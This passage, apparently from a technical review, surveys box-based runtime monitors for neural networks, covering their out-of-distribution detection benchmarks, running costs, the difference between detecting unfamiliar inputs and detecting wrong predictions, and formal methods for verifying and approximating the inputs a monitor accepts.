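*ASAT* (2025) extends the idea by updating the scoring function as well as the threshold. Its guarantee assumes that the labels are correct and that the mix of inputs stays the same. If conditions change, the program would have to detect the change and start again. *ASAT* also focuses on new classes, so it does not address how a monitor should adapt to noise or a change in image resolution.

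## How well the warnings pick out inputs from elsewhere

To count a monitor's misses, researchers need inputs they know are OOD. They can train the network without some classes and treat images of those classes as novel, or take images from another dataset. Images of a left-out class usually share the format and style of the training images, whereas those from another dataset may also differ in background, colour and sharpness, which gives the monitor more to detect.

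### Leaving classes out

Henzinger and colleagues trained each network on the first *k* classes of a dataset, then ran it with its monitor on test images from all the classes. They varied *k* from two upwards on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs. They compared the boxes with softmax thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99 and, on the first two datasets, with the Boolean monitor.

The softmax thresholds did poorly when the network had been trained on few classes. With two classes the top probability can't fall below 50 percent, so Henzinger and colleagues also tried a rescaled version, in which a threshold of 0.9 becomes 0.95, but it still did poorly. They then tried combinations of boxes and thresholds, such as applying the threshold to inputs the boxes had accepted, but found none that was clearly better.

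Henzinger and colleagues count a warning as correct whenever the network's prediction is wrong, so these experiments measure the detection of misclassified images from known classes as well as images from new ones. Misclassifications of known classes matter more as the number of known classes grows. With nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes known, only 1,000 of the 10,000 test images are novel. If the network classifies 71 percent of the others correctly, the lowest accuracy reported for that dataset, it misclassifies 2,610 of them. A monitor could then issue more than 2,000 correct warnings without detecting any novel images.

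This effect occurred with the traffic signs. The network trained on 19 classes made more mistakes than the one trained on 18 because its training had turned out worse. This increased the number of inputs that the monitor should have flagged, even though there were fewer novel images.

### Garments among digits

In their study of resolution boxes, Wu and colleagues instead used a second dataset, mixing MNIST digits with garments from Fashion-MNIST. The monitors on the output layer raised very few false alarms but missed many of the inputs they should have flagged.

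Wu and colleagues also found that choosing the clustering threshold τ separately for each class always allowed a higher F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and the share of OOD inputs detected) than using one value for all classes. This is partly by construction, because the separate settings include every uniform setting, so the best of them can't do worse on the images used to choose them. A comparison on new images would be a better test of whether separate thresholds help.

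The best layer to monitor also changed with the dataset. It was the output layer for the MNIST network, but usually the fourth from last for a network trained on Fashion-MNIST. Wu and colleagues say that no general rule predicts the best layer.

Garments are a fairly easy test for a digit classifier. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan filtered out a large part of them using only the softmax output, with little effect on the digits. They divided the network's outputs by 3 before applying softmax and flagged any image whose top probability was below 0.6. The two experiments used different networks, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a box monitor that misses many garments is not clearly better than this small correction to the baseline.

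### Unfamiliar objects in road scenes

In *BAM*, Wu and colleagues compared boxes with VOS, a method that retrains an object detector using artificial outliers. VOS assumes that the features of each class have a Gaussian distribution around one centre. Boxes don't require this retraining or assume this distribution.

The researchers trained detectors with three convolutional networks on each of two driving datasets, BDD100K and KITTI, and tested them on objects from three other collections, which gives 18 comparisons. In each, they set the monitor to accept 95 percent of the in-distribution objects and measured the share of OOD objects that it also accepted. The boxes accepted a smaller share in 16 of the 18.

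On KITTI, the boxes accepted 5.4 percent of OOD objects on average, compared with 10.9 percent for VOS. On BDD100K, they accepted 32.7 percent, compared with 41.4 percent for VOS. In the worst case, the boxes accepted 47.7 percent.

The detectors were also much weaker on BDD100K. Their mean average precision, a standard measure of how accurately a detector finds and labels objects, was about 32 percent there, compared with 79 to 86 percent on KITTI. A monitor may work better when the network separates its known classes well, although the two datasets differ in many other ways. The experiment compared boxes only with VOS, so it provides little evidence about how they compare with other post-hoc methods for detectors.

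### Boxes on OpenOOD

In March 2026, Yahiaoui and colleagues tested boxes on OpenOOD, so their results can be compared with those of many published detectors. They used a pre-trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class version of ImageNet), and a larger pre-trained network, ResNet-50, for the full ImageNet-1K.

The tables compare their scores with those of seven other methods. KNN is the nearest-neighbour method, MDS is the Mahalanobis method, and RMDS is a later variant of MDS meant to improve near-OOD detection. MSP is the baseline that uses the top softmax probability, and GEN is a newer softmax-based score. VIM combines the network's outputs with a measure of how far the features lie outside the subspace of typical training features. SCALE rescales the internal activations before the network computes its outputs.

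"Averaged" box scores are averages over all classes, weighted by the softmax probabilities. All values are AUROC in percent, averaged over the OOD collections in each group.

| Far-OOD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, averaged count | 94.50 | 88.65 | 94.83 | 95.11 |
| Boxes, averaged distance | 95.08 | 87.55 | 95.07 | 95.13 |
| Boxes, distance for predicted class | 95.15 | 87.26 | 91.35 | 91.20 |
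| KNN | 92.96 | 82.40 | 93.16 | 90.18 |
| MDS | 89.72 | 69.39 | 74.72 | 74.25 |
| RMDS | 92.20 | 82.92 | 88.06 | 86.38 |
| VIM | 93.48 | 81.70 | 91.26 | 92.68 |
| MSP | 90.73 | 77.76 | 90.13 | 85.23 |
| GEN | 91.35 | 79.68 | 91.36 | 89.76 |
| SCALE | 86.39 | 81.42 | 93.98 | 96.53 |

| Near-OOD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, averaged count | 90.74 | 79.96 | 83.58 | 78.60 |
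| Boxes, averaged distance | 90.76 | 80.26 | 84.09 | 77.90 |
| Boxes, distance for predicted class | 90.70 | 77.34 | 79.93 | 74.31 |
| KNN | 90.64 | 80.18 | 81.57 | 71.10 |
| MDS | 84.20 | 58.69 | 61.93 | 55.44 |
| RMDS | 89.80 | 80.15 | 82.57 | 76.99 |
| VIM | 88.68 | 74.98 | 78.68 | 72.08 |
| MSP | 88.03 | 80.27 | 83.34 | 76.02 |
| GEN | 88.20 | 81.31 | 83.68 | 76.85 |
| SCALE | 84.84 | 80.99 | 84.84 | 81.36 |

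On far-OOD data, boxes score highest for three of the four training sets. Their largest margin is on CIFAR-100, where the averaged count reaches 88.65 percent and the best non-box method, RMDS, reaches 82.92 percent. On ImageNet-1K, SCALE scores 1.4 percentage points higher than boxes.

On near-OOD data, boxes have no clear lead on any dataset. They are 0.12 points ahead of KNN on CIFAR-10, but the reported spread of their result is 0.45 points. GEN does better on CIFAR-100, where the best box score matches MSP, a 2016 method that needs no access to hidden layers. SCALE does better on both versions of ImageNet.

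The boxes have a large lead on CIFAR-100 far-OOD because they do fairly well on all four collections, though they came first only on textures. An ensemble version of the Mahalanobis method got 98.21 percent on MNIST digits but 42.27 percent on scenes from Places365, which is worse than guessing. The averaged count got 87.98 percent on the digits and 81.46 percent on the scenes. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of OOD input to expect would prefer the boxes, but one who expects only digits would not.

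A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If the threshold for the averaged count is set to catch 95 percent of far-OOD images, the monitor also flags 20 percent of ordinary images on CIFAR-10, 42 percent on CIFAR-100 and 22 percent on ImageNet-1K. For near-OOD images, these figures rise to 34, 58 and 66 percent. SCALE, the best rival on ImageNet-1K, is only slightly better, flagging 60 percent of ordinary images in the near-OOD test. A system that acts on every warning couldn't use any of these detectors at that setting.

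### Transformers reverse the pattern

For ImageNet-1K, Yahiaoui and colleagues also tested two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The table again gives AUROC in percent.

| Method | ViT-B/16, far | ViT-B/16, near | Swin-T, far | Swin-T, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, averaged count | 92.02 | 82.33 | 92.98 | 83.02 |
| Boxes, averaged distance | 92.14 | 81.20 | 93.03 | 82.33 |
| VIM | 92.84 | 77.03 | 93.20 | 75.24 |
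| RMDS | 92.60 | 80.09 | 92.34 | 78.34 |
| MDS | 92.60 | 79.04 | 91.49 | 75.18 |
| GEN | 91.35 | 76.30 | 90.98 | 78.97 |
| KNN | 90.81 | 74.11 | 89.37 | 71.62 |

Here boxes lead on near-OOD data, by 2.2 points for ViT-B/16 and 4.1 points for Swin-T, while VIM is slightly ahead on far-OOD data. One possible reason is that the transformer monitor uses only the output of the last block, since adding earlier layers made near-OOD detection worse on CIFAR-100. No experiment has isolated this cause.

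The transformer results don't include SCALE, the strongest competitor in the convolutional tests, so they don't show whether boxes would outperform it. The results for ASH, the method SCALE builds on, give some reason to think they would. Like SCALE, ASH modifies internal activations. It reached 95.74 percent on far-OOD data with the ResNet-50 but only 51.56 percent with ViT-B/16 and 44.64 percent with Swin-T, about the level of random guessing. Boxes stayed above 90 percent with all three networks.

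All these tests use images. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) applies box monitors to language models to filter their inputs. It places the monitors on the small sets of weights that engineers add to a model when they fine-tune it.

### How fair the OpenOOD comparison is

OpenOOD provides validation data for tuning a detector, but Yahiaoui and colleagues did not use it because they argue that their method is stable enough to work without tuning. They kept most of the settings, such as the rule for the number of clusters, the same for every dataset.

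The monitored layers were an exception. The monitor used one convolutional layer fewer for ImageNet than for CIFAR, and Yahiaoui and colleagues don't explain why. They had also compared several choices of layers on the CIFAR test collections, so they could see how each choice affected the final results. However, three convolutional layers had given better far-OOD results than the two they chose, so they did not simply choose the best-scoring option.

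Reporting several box scores but only one score for each rival method also favours the boxes, because readers naturally compare the best box score with the rivals' scores. This makes little difference here, since the averaged count still comes first on the same four of the eight convolutional tests if we choose it in advance as the only box score.

The rivals' results are a bigger concern. Yahiaoui and colleagues took them from earlier papers and the OpenOOD leaderboard instead of running the methods again, and some of the numbers don't fit together:

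- For the ensemble version of the Mahalanobis method on ImageNet-1K far-OOD, the summary gives 74.25 percent and the detailed results give 67.52.
- On CIFAR-10 far-OOD, SCALE has an average of 86.39 percent over four collections. The three individual results listed are 98.72, 94.97 and 91.74, so the fourth would have to be about 60. The individual results and the average probably come from different set-ups.
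- SCALE has exactly the same near-OOD result, 84.84 percent, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, which may be a copying error.

These problems make the comparison with SCALE on CIFAR unreliable, but they don't affect the finding that boxes beat KNN, RMDS and VIM on far-OOD data there.

Yahiaoui and colleagues also don't compare their method with the original box monitor, which only accepts or rejects inputs and so has no score from which to compute an AUROC. They could still have plotted its single pair of error rates, or ranked inputs by how much the boxes must grow to include them, as Henzinger and colleagues did. The closest substitute is a version of the new method that monitors only the penultimate layer, but it also uses the new clustering and scoring, so the results don't show how much the new method improves on the original.

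The newest method in the comparison is SCALE, from 2024, so any lead in these tables is over methods that were at least two years old. New methods have continued to appear on OpenOOD.

### A comparison by another group

*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that tunes and compares monitors for a given network. Its library has 19 monitors, including Henzinger and colleagues' boxes. For example, a user can ask for the monitor that detects the largest share of blurred images while accepting at least 70 percent of ordinary ones. The tool then tries different settings on validation images and tests the result on separate images.

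Azeem and colleagues compared the monitors on a fully connected MNIST network, but left out the boxes because a box monitor has no single threshold to vary. The comparison shows how much a detector's performance depends on the kind of OOD input. The table gives AUROC in percent for some of the methods.

| OOD input | GradNorm | MDS | Energy | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with Gaussian noise | 89 | 62 | 65 | 35 |
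| Digits with more contrast | 20 | 64 | 41 | 59 |
| Digits with inverted colours | 0 | 100 | 21 | 79 |
| Rotated digits | 79 | 69 | 61 | 39 |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 84 | 98 | 82 | 18 |

GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients, was the best method on noise and among the worst on inverted colours. Its AUROC of 0 on inverted colours means that it scored every inverted digit as more ordinary than every normal digit. Reversing the score would separate the two groups perfectly, but an engineer would need OOD examples to know to reverse it.

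The last two columns suggest an error in the experiment. Energy is a smoothed version of the largest output, so the two scores should give similar results. Instead, their results add up to exactly 100 on every row, as they would if the scores were nearly identical and one were reversed. This makes the rankings between methods doubtful, but not the variation within each column, since reversing a score would not make it more consistent from row to row.

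An average over OOD collections can hide the same kind of variation in a box monitor's results, so Azeem and colleagues recommend reporting each type of OOD input separately.

### What the checks cost

Boxes are fast enough for most uses. The table gives running times for complete monitors. The experiments ran on different computers, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

| Monitor and data | Time to build | Time to check |
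|---|---|---|
| Henzinger and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 183 s | 5.6 s for 10,000 images |
| Henzinger and colleagues, traffic signs | 7.4 s | 9.2 s for 12,630 images |
| Wu and colleagues, 480 monitors on MNIST | 2,473 s | 85 s for all monitors |
| *BAM*, KITTI | not given | 0.3 ms, added to 40.8 ms |
| *BAM*, BDD100K | not given | 9.0 ms, added to 85.4 ms |
| Yahiaoui and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 60 s | 0.8 s for the test set, added to 4 s |

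Henzinger and colleagues needed less than a millisecond per image on an ordinary laptop, even when they monitored several layers.

*BAM* claims an overhead of 1.65 percent, but its timings give 0.7 percent on KITTI and 10.5 percent on BDD100K, where the monitor had thousands of boxes for a single class.

The 0.8 seconds reported by Yahiaoui and colleagues covers only the score for the predicted class. They give no running time for the averaged scores, which performed best on most of their tests but require checking the boxes of every class, and ImageNet-1K has a thousand classes. An engineer could save time by skipping classes to which the network gives almost no probability, since these barely affect the average.

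### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

OpenOOD measures whether a monitor can distinguish images from different sources. In most applications, it is more urgent to know whether the network's prediction is wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should judge monitors by how well they discard incorrect predictions, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. A model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is accurate enough to use. This set can exclude some inputs from the training distribution and include some from outside it.

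Suppose a network reads 1,000 road signs, 100 of them covered in snow, and that its training data contained no snow.

| | Network is right | Network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary signs | 855 | 45 |
| 100 snowy signs | 60 | 40 |

A perfect OOD detector flags exactly the 100 snowy signs and has an AUROC of 100 percent. But 60 of its warnings discard a correct prediction, and it accepts 45 of the network's 85 errors. A monitor that flagged exactly those 85 errors would be ideal for the driver but would score poorly on an OOD benchmark, because it would flag 45 ordinary signs and accept 60 snowy ones.

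If the 100 unusual signs were of new types instead, every prediction for them would be wrong, since the network has no correct class to choose. All of the OOD detector's warnings would then be useful, although it would still accept the 45 errors on ordinary signs. The gap between OOD detection and error detection depends on what makes the inputs unusual. It is largest for known objects in new conditions, where a good network is often still right.

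In experiments on popular datasets, Guérin and colleagues found that comparing monitors as OOD detectors does not identify the one that best detects the network's errors. Boxes' lead on far-OOD data may therefore not carry over to error detection. OpenOOD's results can't show whether it does, because the benchmark counts a warning about a misclassified ordinary image as a false alarm.

Later work has adopted the distinction. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for a model's errors, but notes that many OOD detectors can also serve as error detectors if engineers evaluate them on that task. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose a monitor's threshold, defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, whatever distribution the inputs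 come from. It also points out that the training set, which OOD research treats as in-distribution by definition, usually contains images that the network misclassifies.

Some evidence suggests that monitors of internal features can find errors on ordinary inputs, but only a small share of those errors. In the early MNIST experiment with on/off patterns, the network had misclassified nearly a third of the digits that the monitor flagged at a Hamming distance of two, but these made up only about one in six of the network's errors.

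A box monitor can miss inputs that the network misclassifies. When a network mistakes a yield sign for a stop sign, it often does so because the image's late-layer features resemble those of stop signs, so they may well fall inside the monitor's stop-sign boxes. The closer the features are to those of a typical stop sign, the more confident the network is likely to be and the less likely the monitor is to warn.

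Replacing OOD detection with error detection would not make the goal easier. In a two-class task, a monitor that recognised every wrong prediction would let us correct them all by switching to the other class, so building a perfect monitor is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Measuring errors also requires correct labels for images from the new conditions, whereas testing OOD detection requires only knowing where the images came from. A warning about an unfamiliar input can be useful even if the prediction is right, for example when developers want to know that snow has started to appear in a camera's images.

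Some errors are easier to detect from a network's outputs than from its internal features. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes a monitor that uses only an object detector's outputs. It checks for objects with an implausible size or position, labels that change from one frame to the next and objects that suddenly disappear. If the detector labels a pedestrian as a bicycle for a single frame, the features may be ordinary in every frame, so a box would accept each prediction, but the change in label reveals the mistake.

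## What can be proved about accepted inputs

A box monitor can accept inputs that the network gets wrong, and testing on images can't cover every input it might accept. But a box is a precisely defined set, so we can sometimes prove that a statement holds for every point in it. The statement then applies to every accepted input, including untested ones.

### From the box to the output

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, recorded neuron ranges to prove that the network's outputs are safe for accepted inputs. They divide the network at the monitored layer into φ, the part up to that layer, and g, the part after it, so the network's output for an input x is g(φ(x)). Suppose we can prove that g gives a safe output for every point of the box B. If the monitor accepts x, then φ(x) lies in B, so g(φ(x)) is safe.

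This is an example of assume-guarantee reasoning. The proof assumes that the features lie in the box, and the monitor checks that assumption for each input while the system runs. Since the proof concerns only g, adding layers to φ doesn't make it harder. If the monitor has several boxes, the proof has to cover each of them.

In the four-point example, the box after ReLU is [1, 3] × [0, 2]. Suppose the network outputs h₁ − h₂, the difference between the two features. Within the box, the smallest value of this difference is 1 − 2 = −1 and the largest is 3 − 0 = 3, so every accepted input has an output between −1 and 3. This bound holds even for the accepted input (−100, 102), which is more than 140 away from every training input. Its features are (2, 0), so its output is 2.

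A bounded output can still be wrong. If the output were a steering angle in degrees, the proof would rule out a sharp turn, but we couldn't determine from the proof or the training data whether 2 degrees is the right angle for (−100, 102). People can also craft abnormal inputs that land inside a box, and the outputs for these are bounded too but may be wrong.

Many monitors don't meet the conditions of the proof. The box has to limit everything that g receives, so if a monitor watches only some of a layer's neurons, the proof needs other limits on the rest. A monitor that tolerates one violation would accept the features (1000, 0), which give an output of 1,000. Checking normalised features doesn't limit the size of the values that g receives. A threshold t on the exceedance distance is less of a problem. No accepted feature can be more than t outside its interval, so it is enough to prove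 that g is safe on a box widened by t on every side.

### A network that suggests where to steer

Cheng and colleagues applied their method to a network that Audi developed as a backup to another system. The network takes a camera image and computes the next waypoint and orientation for a car to follow. They wanted to prove statements such as "when the road bends to the right, the network never suggests steering to the far left".

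Nobody can express "the road bends to the right" as limits on pixel values, so Cheng and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise right bends from the same late-layer values that the monitor checks. The proof has to show that the box contains no point for which the classifier reports a right bend and the network outputs steering to the far left.

The verification used mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), an optimisation method for problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU neuron that could be on or off gets a variable that is 0 or 1, and the remaining constraints are linear. If the solver establishes that no counterexample exists, the statement is proved. If it finds one, the network may still be safe, because the counterexample may lie in a corner of the box that no real image reaches.

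The box came from images of a stretch of the German A9 motorway in different weather and lanes. A proof that covered all possible pixel values would not need a monitor, but attempts at such a proof always produced counterexamples that experts rejected as unrealistic, such as images without texture.

Using the box, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network never suggests steering to the far left on a right bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight there, which could take the car off the road. They suspect that the network itself is the main reason they could not prove this.

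Cheng and colleagues also found that minima and maxima alone often gave bounds that were too loose. In the four-point example, the training inputs have outputs between 0 and 2, but the box only guarantees outputs between −1 and 3. The extremes −1 and 3 come from the corners (1, 2) and (3, 0), where there is no training data. In some cases, they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. Here, that would add the condition 0 ≤ h₁ − h₂ ≤ 2, which narrows the guaranteed output to between 0 and 2, although the monitor would still accept the input (−100, 102).

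The result also depends on how well the small classifier recognises right bends. If 2 percent of all images show a right bend that the classifier misses, the proof doesn't cover those images. For some other properties, such as whether the adjacent lanes have traffic, the classifier did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the late layers had discarded this information because choosing a waypoint didn't require it.

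Each proof applies to one box and one set of weights. Engineers have to check the added space if they widen the box after a false alarm, and check g again if they retrain the later layers. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) describes how to reuse results from an earlier proof. Its experiments used a one-tenth-scale vehicle and covered only the layers after the convolutions, because the available tools could not handle the whole network. The researchers stored ranges for the values in these layers, then tuned the network further to get four new versions. Checking that these stayed within the stored ranges took less than a tenth of the effort of the original proof.

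### Boxes that tolerate small changes

We can also prove that a monitor will not warn about certain inputs. An ordinary box accepts all the inputs used to fit it, but a tiny change to one of them can trigger a warning. In the four-point example, (2, 1) has the largest recorded sum, 3, so the monitor flags (2.01, 1).

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* prevents such warnings by building the box in three steps:

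1. Choose Δ, the largest change to allow in each coordinate of an input.
2. For each training input, compute an interval for every monitored neuron that is guaranteed to contain its value after any allowed change. The program does this by passing intervals through the network, layer by layer.
3. For each neuron, use the lowest and highest ends of these intervals as the limits of the box.

If a new input is within Δ of a training input in every coordinate, its features lie in the intervals computed for that training input. The box contains those intervals, so the monitor accepts the new input.

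With Δ = 0.1 in the four-point example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ can each change by up to 0.2. The pre-activation box grows from [1, 3] × [−1, 2] to [0.8, 3.2] × [−1.2, 2.2], and the monitor now accepts the input (2.01, 1). A neuron with larger weights would get a wider margin.

The guarantee doesn't limit the overall false-alarm rate. A new photograph of a stop sign usually differs from every training photograph by much more than a slight change in each pixel, so the monitor may still flag it.

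The wider box contains the ordinary one, so it can only increase the number of misses. In the example, the accepted area grows from 3 to 4.08. The four squares of inputs within 0.1 of a training input have a total area of 0.16, so the guarantee does not cover most of the added area.

Passing intervals through several layers can widen the box further, because interval arithmetic ignores how neurons are related. Suppose the monitor also checks h₁ − h₂. For the training input (1, 0) with Δ = 0.1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0.8 and 1.2, so interval arithmetic puts their difference between −0.4 and 0.4. But the difference equals 2x₂ for these inputs, so it actually lies between −0.2 and 0.2. This excess can build up with depth. Zonotopes and star sets, which are shapes that represent some relations between neurons, can reduce it but require more computation.

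Engineers can also apply the changes at a hidden layer instead of at the input, so that the excess builds up over fewer layers. The guarantee then covers inputs whose values at that layer are close to those of a training input, even if the images look different.

In the test-track experiment described earlier, wider boxes cut false alarms by 80 percent, and the monitor detected unusual conditions about as often as before. But the paper gives no detection rates, so we can't tell how many extra misses the wider boxes caused.

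A wider box also makes it harder to prove that the output is safe. With Δ = 0.1, the post-activation box becomes [0.8, 3.2] × [0, 2.2], so the output h₁ − h₂ can range from −1.4 to 3.2. If the output must never exceed 3, the proof works for the ordinary box but fails for the wider one.

### Enclosing the accepted region

Neither kind of proof describes the accepted region as a whole. For a box on ReLU features, this region (the box's preimage) is a union of convex polyhedra, but there can be far too many to list. Researchers therefore approximate such preimages from the outside or the inside. The monitor flags every input outside an over-approximation, which contains the whole region, and accepts every input in an under-approximation, which lies within the region.

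Running the monitor is the easier way to check a single input. The approximations are useful for proving statements about infinitely many inputs, for example that the monitor flags every image below a certain brightness. Researchers developed them mainly to study a network's outputs, but they also apply to a box on an internal layer, since a box is a set of linear limits on that layer's values.

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduced the over-approximation algorithm INVPROP. For each of several directions in input space, INVPROP computes a limit that no input in the preimage can exceed. The points within all these limits form a convex set that contains the preimage.

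INVPROP gets tighter limits than earlier methods because it uses the input and output constraints together. Kotha and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1) for an input x between −2 and 2. We want to know which inputs give an output between 1 and 1.02. Working forward from the input shows only that x is between −2 and 2. Working backward from the output, without using the link between the two neurons, shows only that x is at most 1.02. But the output is below 1 if x is negative and equals 2x + 1 otherwise, so x must be between 0 and 0.01.

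"Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages" also applies INVPROP to OOD detection, although not to a box monitor. The network takes two numbers and has two hidden layers of 200 neurons. It has one output for each of two known classes and a third for OOD inputs. Its training data were two separate clusters of points and random points away from both. INVPROP then enclosed the set of inputs that the network treats as in-distribution.

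| Method | Enclosed area relative to the true area | Time |
|---|---|---|
| INVPROP | 4.39 | 3.8 s |
| INVPROP, with the input square split into quarters | 1.14 | 12.0 s |
| MILP, without splitting | 1.47 | 1,562 s |

Splitting helps because the true set is not convex, and a union of four convex shapes can fit it more closely than a single convex shape can.

### Approximating from both sides

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also computes under-approximations. For each ReLU neuron that could be on or off, it bounds the neuron's output between two straight lines, which gives linear lower and upper bounds on the network's outputs. An input belongs to the preimage if both bounds meet the requirements there, and lies outside it if the bounds show that the requirements can't be met.

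We can try this on the four-point example with three monitored features: the pre-activations s = x₁ + x₂ and t = x₁ − x₂, and the second-layer feature h₁ − h₂ with its interval [0, 2]. The accepted region has area 2. Within the box, s is always positive, so h₁ = s. But t ranges from −1 to 2, so the second neuron can be on or off. Its output h₂ is at least t and at most 2(t + 1)/3, which means that

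s − 2(t + 1)/3 ≤ h₁ − h₂ ≤ s − t.

- For the under-approximation, we keep the inputs for which the lower bound is at least 0 and the upper bound is at most 2. They have an area of 1.625.
- For the over-approximation, we keep the inputs for which the upper bound is at least 0 and the lower bound is at most 2. They have an area of 2.375.

If we then split the inputs at t = 0, h₂ equals t on one side and 0 on the other. Both approximations now match the accepted region, which has area 2.

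PREMAP repeats this kind of split, each time choosing the part of the input space where the approximation is furthest from the preimage. It can split on an input coordinate or on whether a neuron is on. The result is valid whenever the program stops, and more time usually makes it tighter. The program estimates areas and volumes by random sampling, but whether an approximation lies inside the preimage or contains it does not depend on the sample.

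*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents an improved version, PREMAP2. On Kotha and colleagues' OOD network, PREMAP2 took 2.9 seconds to find an over-approximation with at most 1.1 times the true area, and 6.9 seconds to find an under-approximation that covers at least 90 percent of it. Björklund and colleagues call inputs outside the over-approximation "certified outliers" and those inside the under-approximation "certified non-outliers", while inputs in between remain undecided. The certificate applies only to the network's answer, so a certified non-outlier can still be unlike anything in the training data.

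### How far the preimage methods reach

Finding even one input that violates a given property of a neural network is NP-complete. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting all such inputs is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Computing a preimage exactly is at least as hard as counting these inputs. No known algorithm solves any of these problems quickly in every case.

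*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents RF-ProVe, a method that trades certainty for speed. It covers most of the preimage with boxes in input space. Decision trees propose the boxes, and RF-ProVe keeps a box only if about 1,380 random points in it all belong to the preimage. If less than 99.5 percent of a box belongs to the preimage, the box has less than a 0.1 percent chance of passing this test, but if the method tests 1,000 such boxes, one could well pass.

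Marzari and colleagues compared the methods on networks for aircraft collision avoidance and on a larger network, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, for a control task called Dubinsrejoin. The goal was to cover at least 90 percent of the preimage with as few pieces as possible.

| Method | Collision avoidance | Dubinsrejoin |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 131 pieces, 100% covered, 6,352 s | network too large |
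| PREMAP | 15 pieces, 90.8% covered, 12.8 s | 1,002 pieces, 78.7% covered, 656 s |
| RF-ProVe | 15 pieces, 90.5% covered, 0.3 s | 136 pieces, 90.1% covered, 66 s |

On Dubinsrejoin, about 0.3 percent of the volume that RF-ProVe returned did not belong to the preimage. PREMAP's pieces contain no such errors.

Images are much harder because they have so many inputs. Zhang and colleagues used an MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons, but let only part of an image vary. They looked for the preimage, the set of changes that leave the predicted digit correct. When the pixels of a 3×3 square in the centre could take any value, a single polytope covered the whole preimage. With a 4×4 square, 678 polytopes covered only 43 percent of the preimage after more than eight minutes.

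PREMAP2 can also handle small convolutional networks. Björklund and colleagues tested it on 32×32 images of traffic signs in which a patch of 3×3 to 6×6 pixels could vary. PREMAP2 reached 90 percent coverage within ten minutes in 70 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for the original PREMAP.

INVPROP has run on a network with 167,000 neurons and 8,112 inputs, but only to help prove that small changes to a given image don't affect an object detector. It used the output constraints to tighten neuron ranges in just two layers and did not compute a preimage. Kotha and colleagues warn that the computation needed to tighten every layer grows with the square of the network's depth, and that splitting the input space may not work in high dimensions.

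The box monitors tested on CIFAR images have 3,072 input coordinates, far more than the 36 pixels in PREMAP2's largest patches. None of these experiments comes close to describing all the inputs such a monitor accepts. Normalised features add another difficulty because their limits are not linear.

An engineer could instead ask a narrower question about a small network with unnormalised features. For example, the engineer could take one picture of a stop sign, let a 4×4 patch vary to represent a sticker, and compute which patches keep the features inside the box. An under-approximation of this set would contain only patches that the monitor accepts. If some of them make the network misread the sign, the engineer has found a set of errors that the monitor misses.
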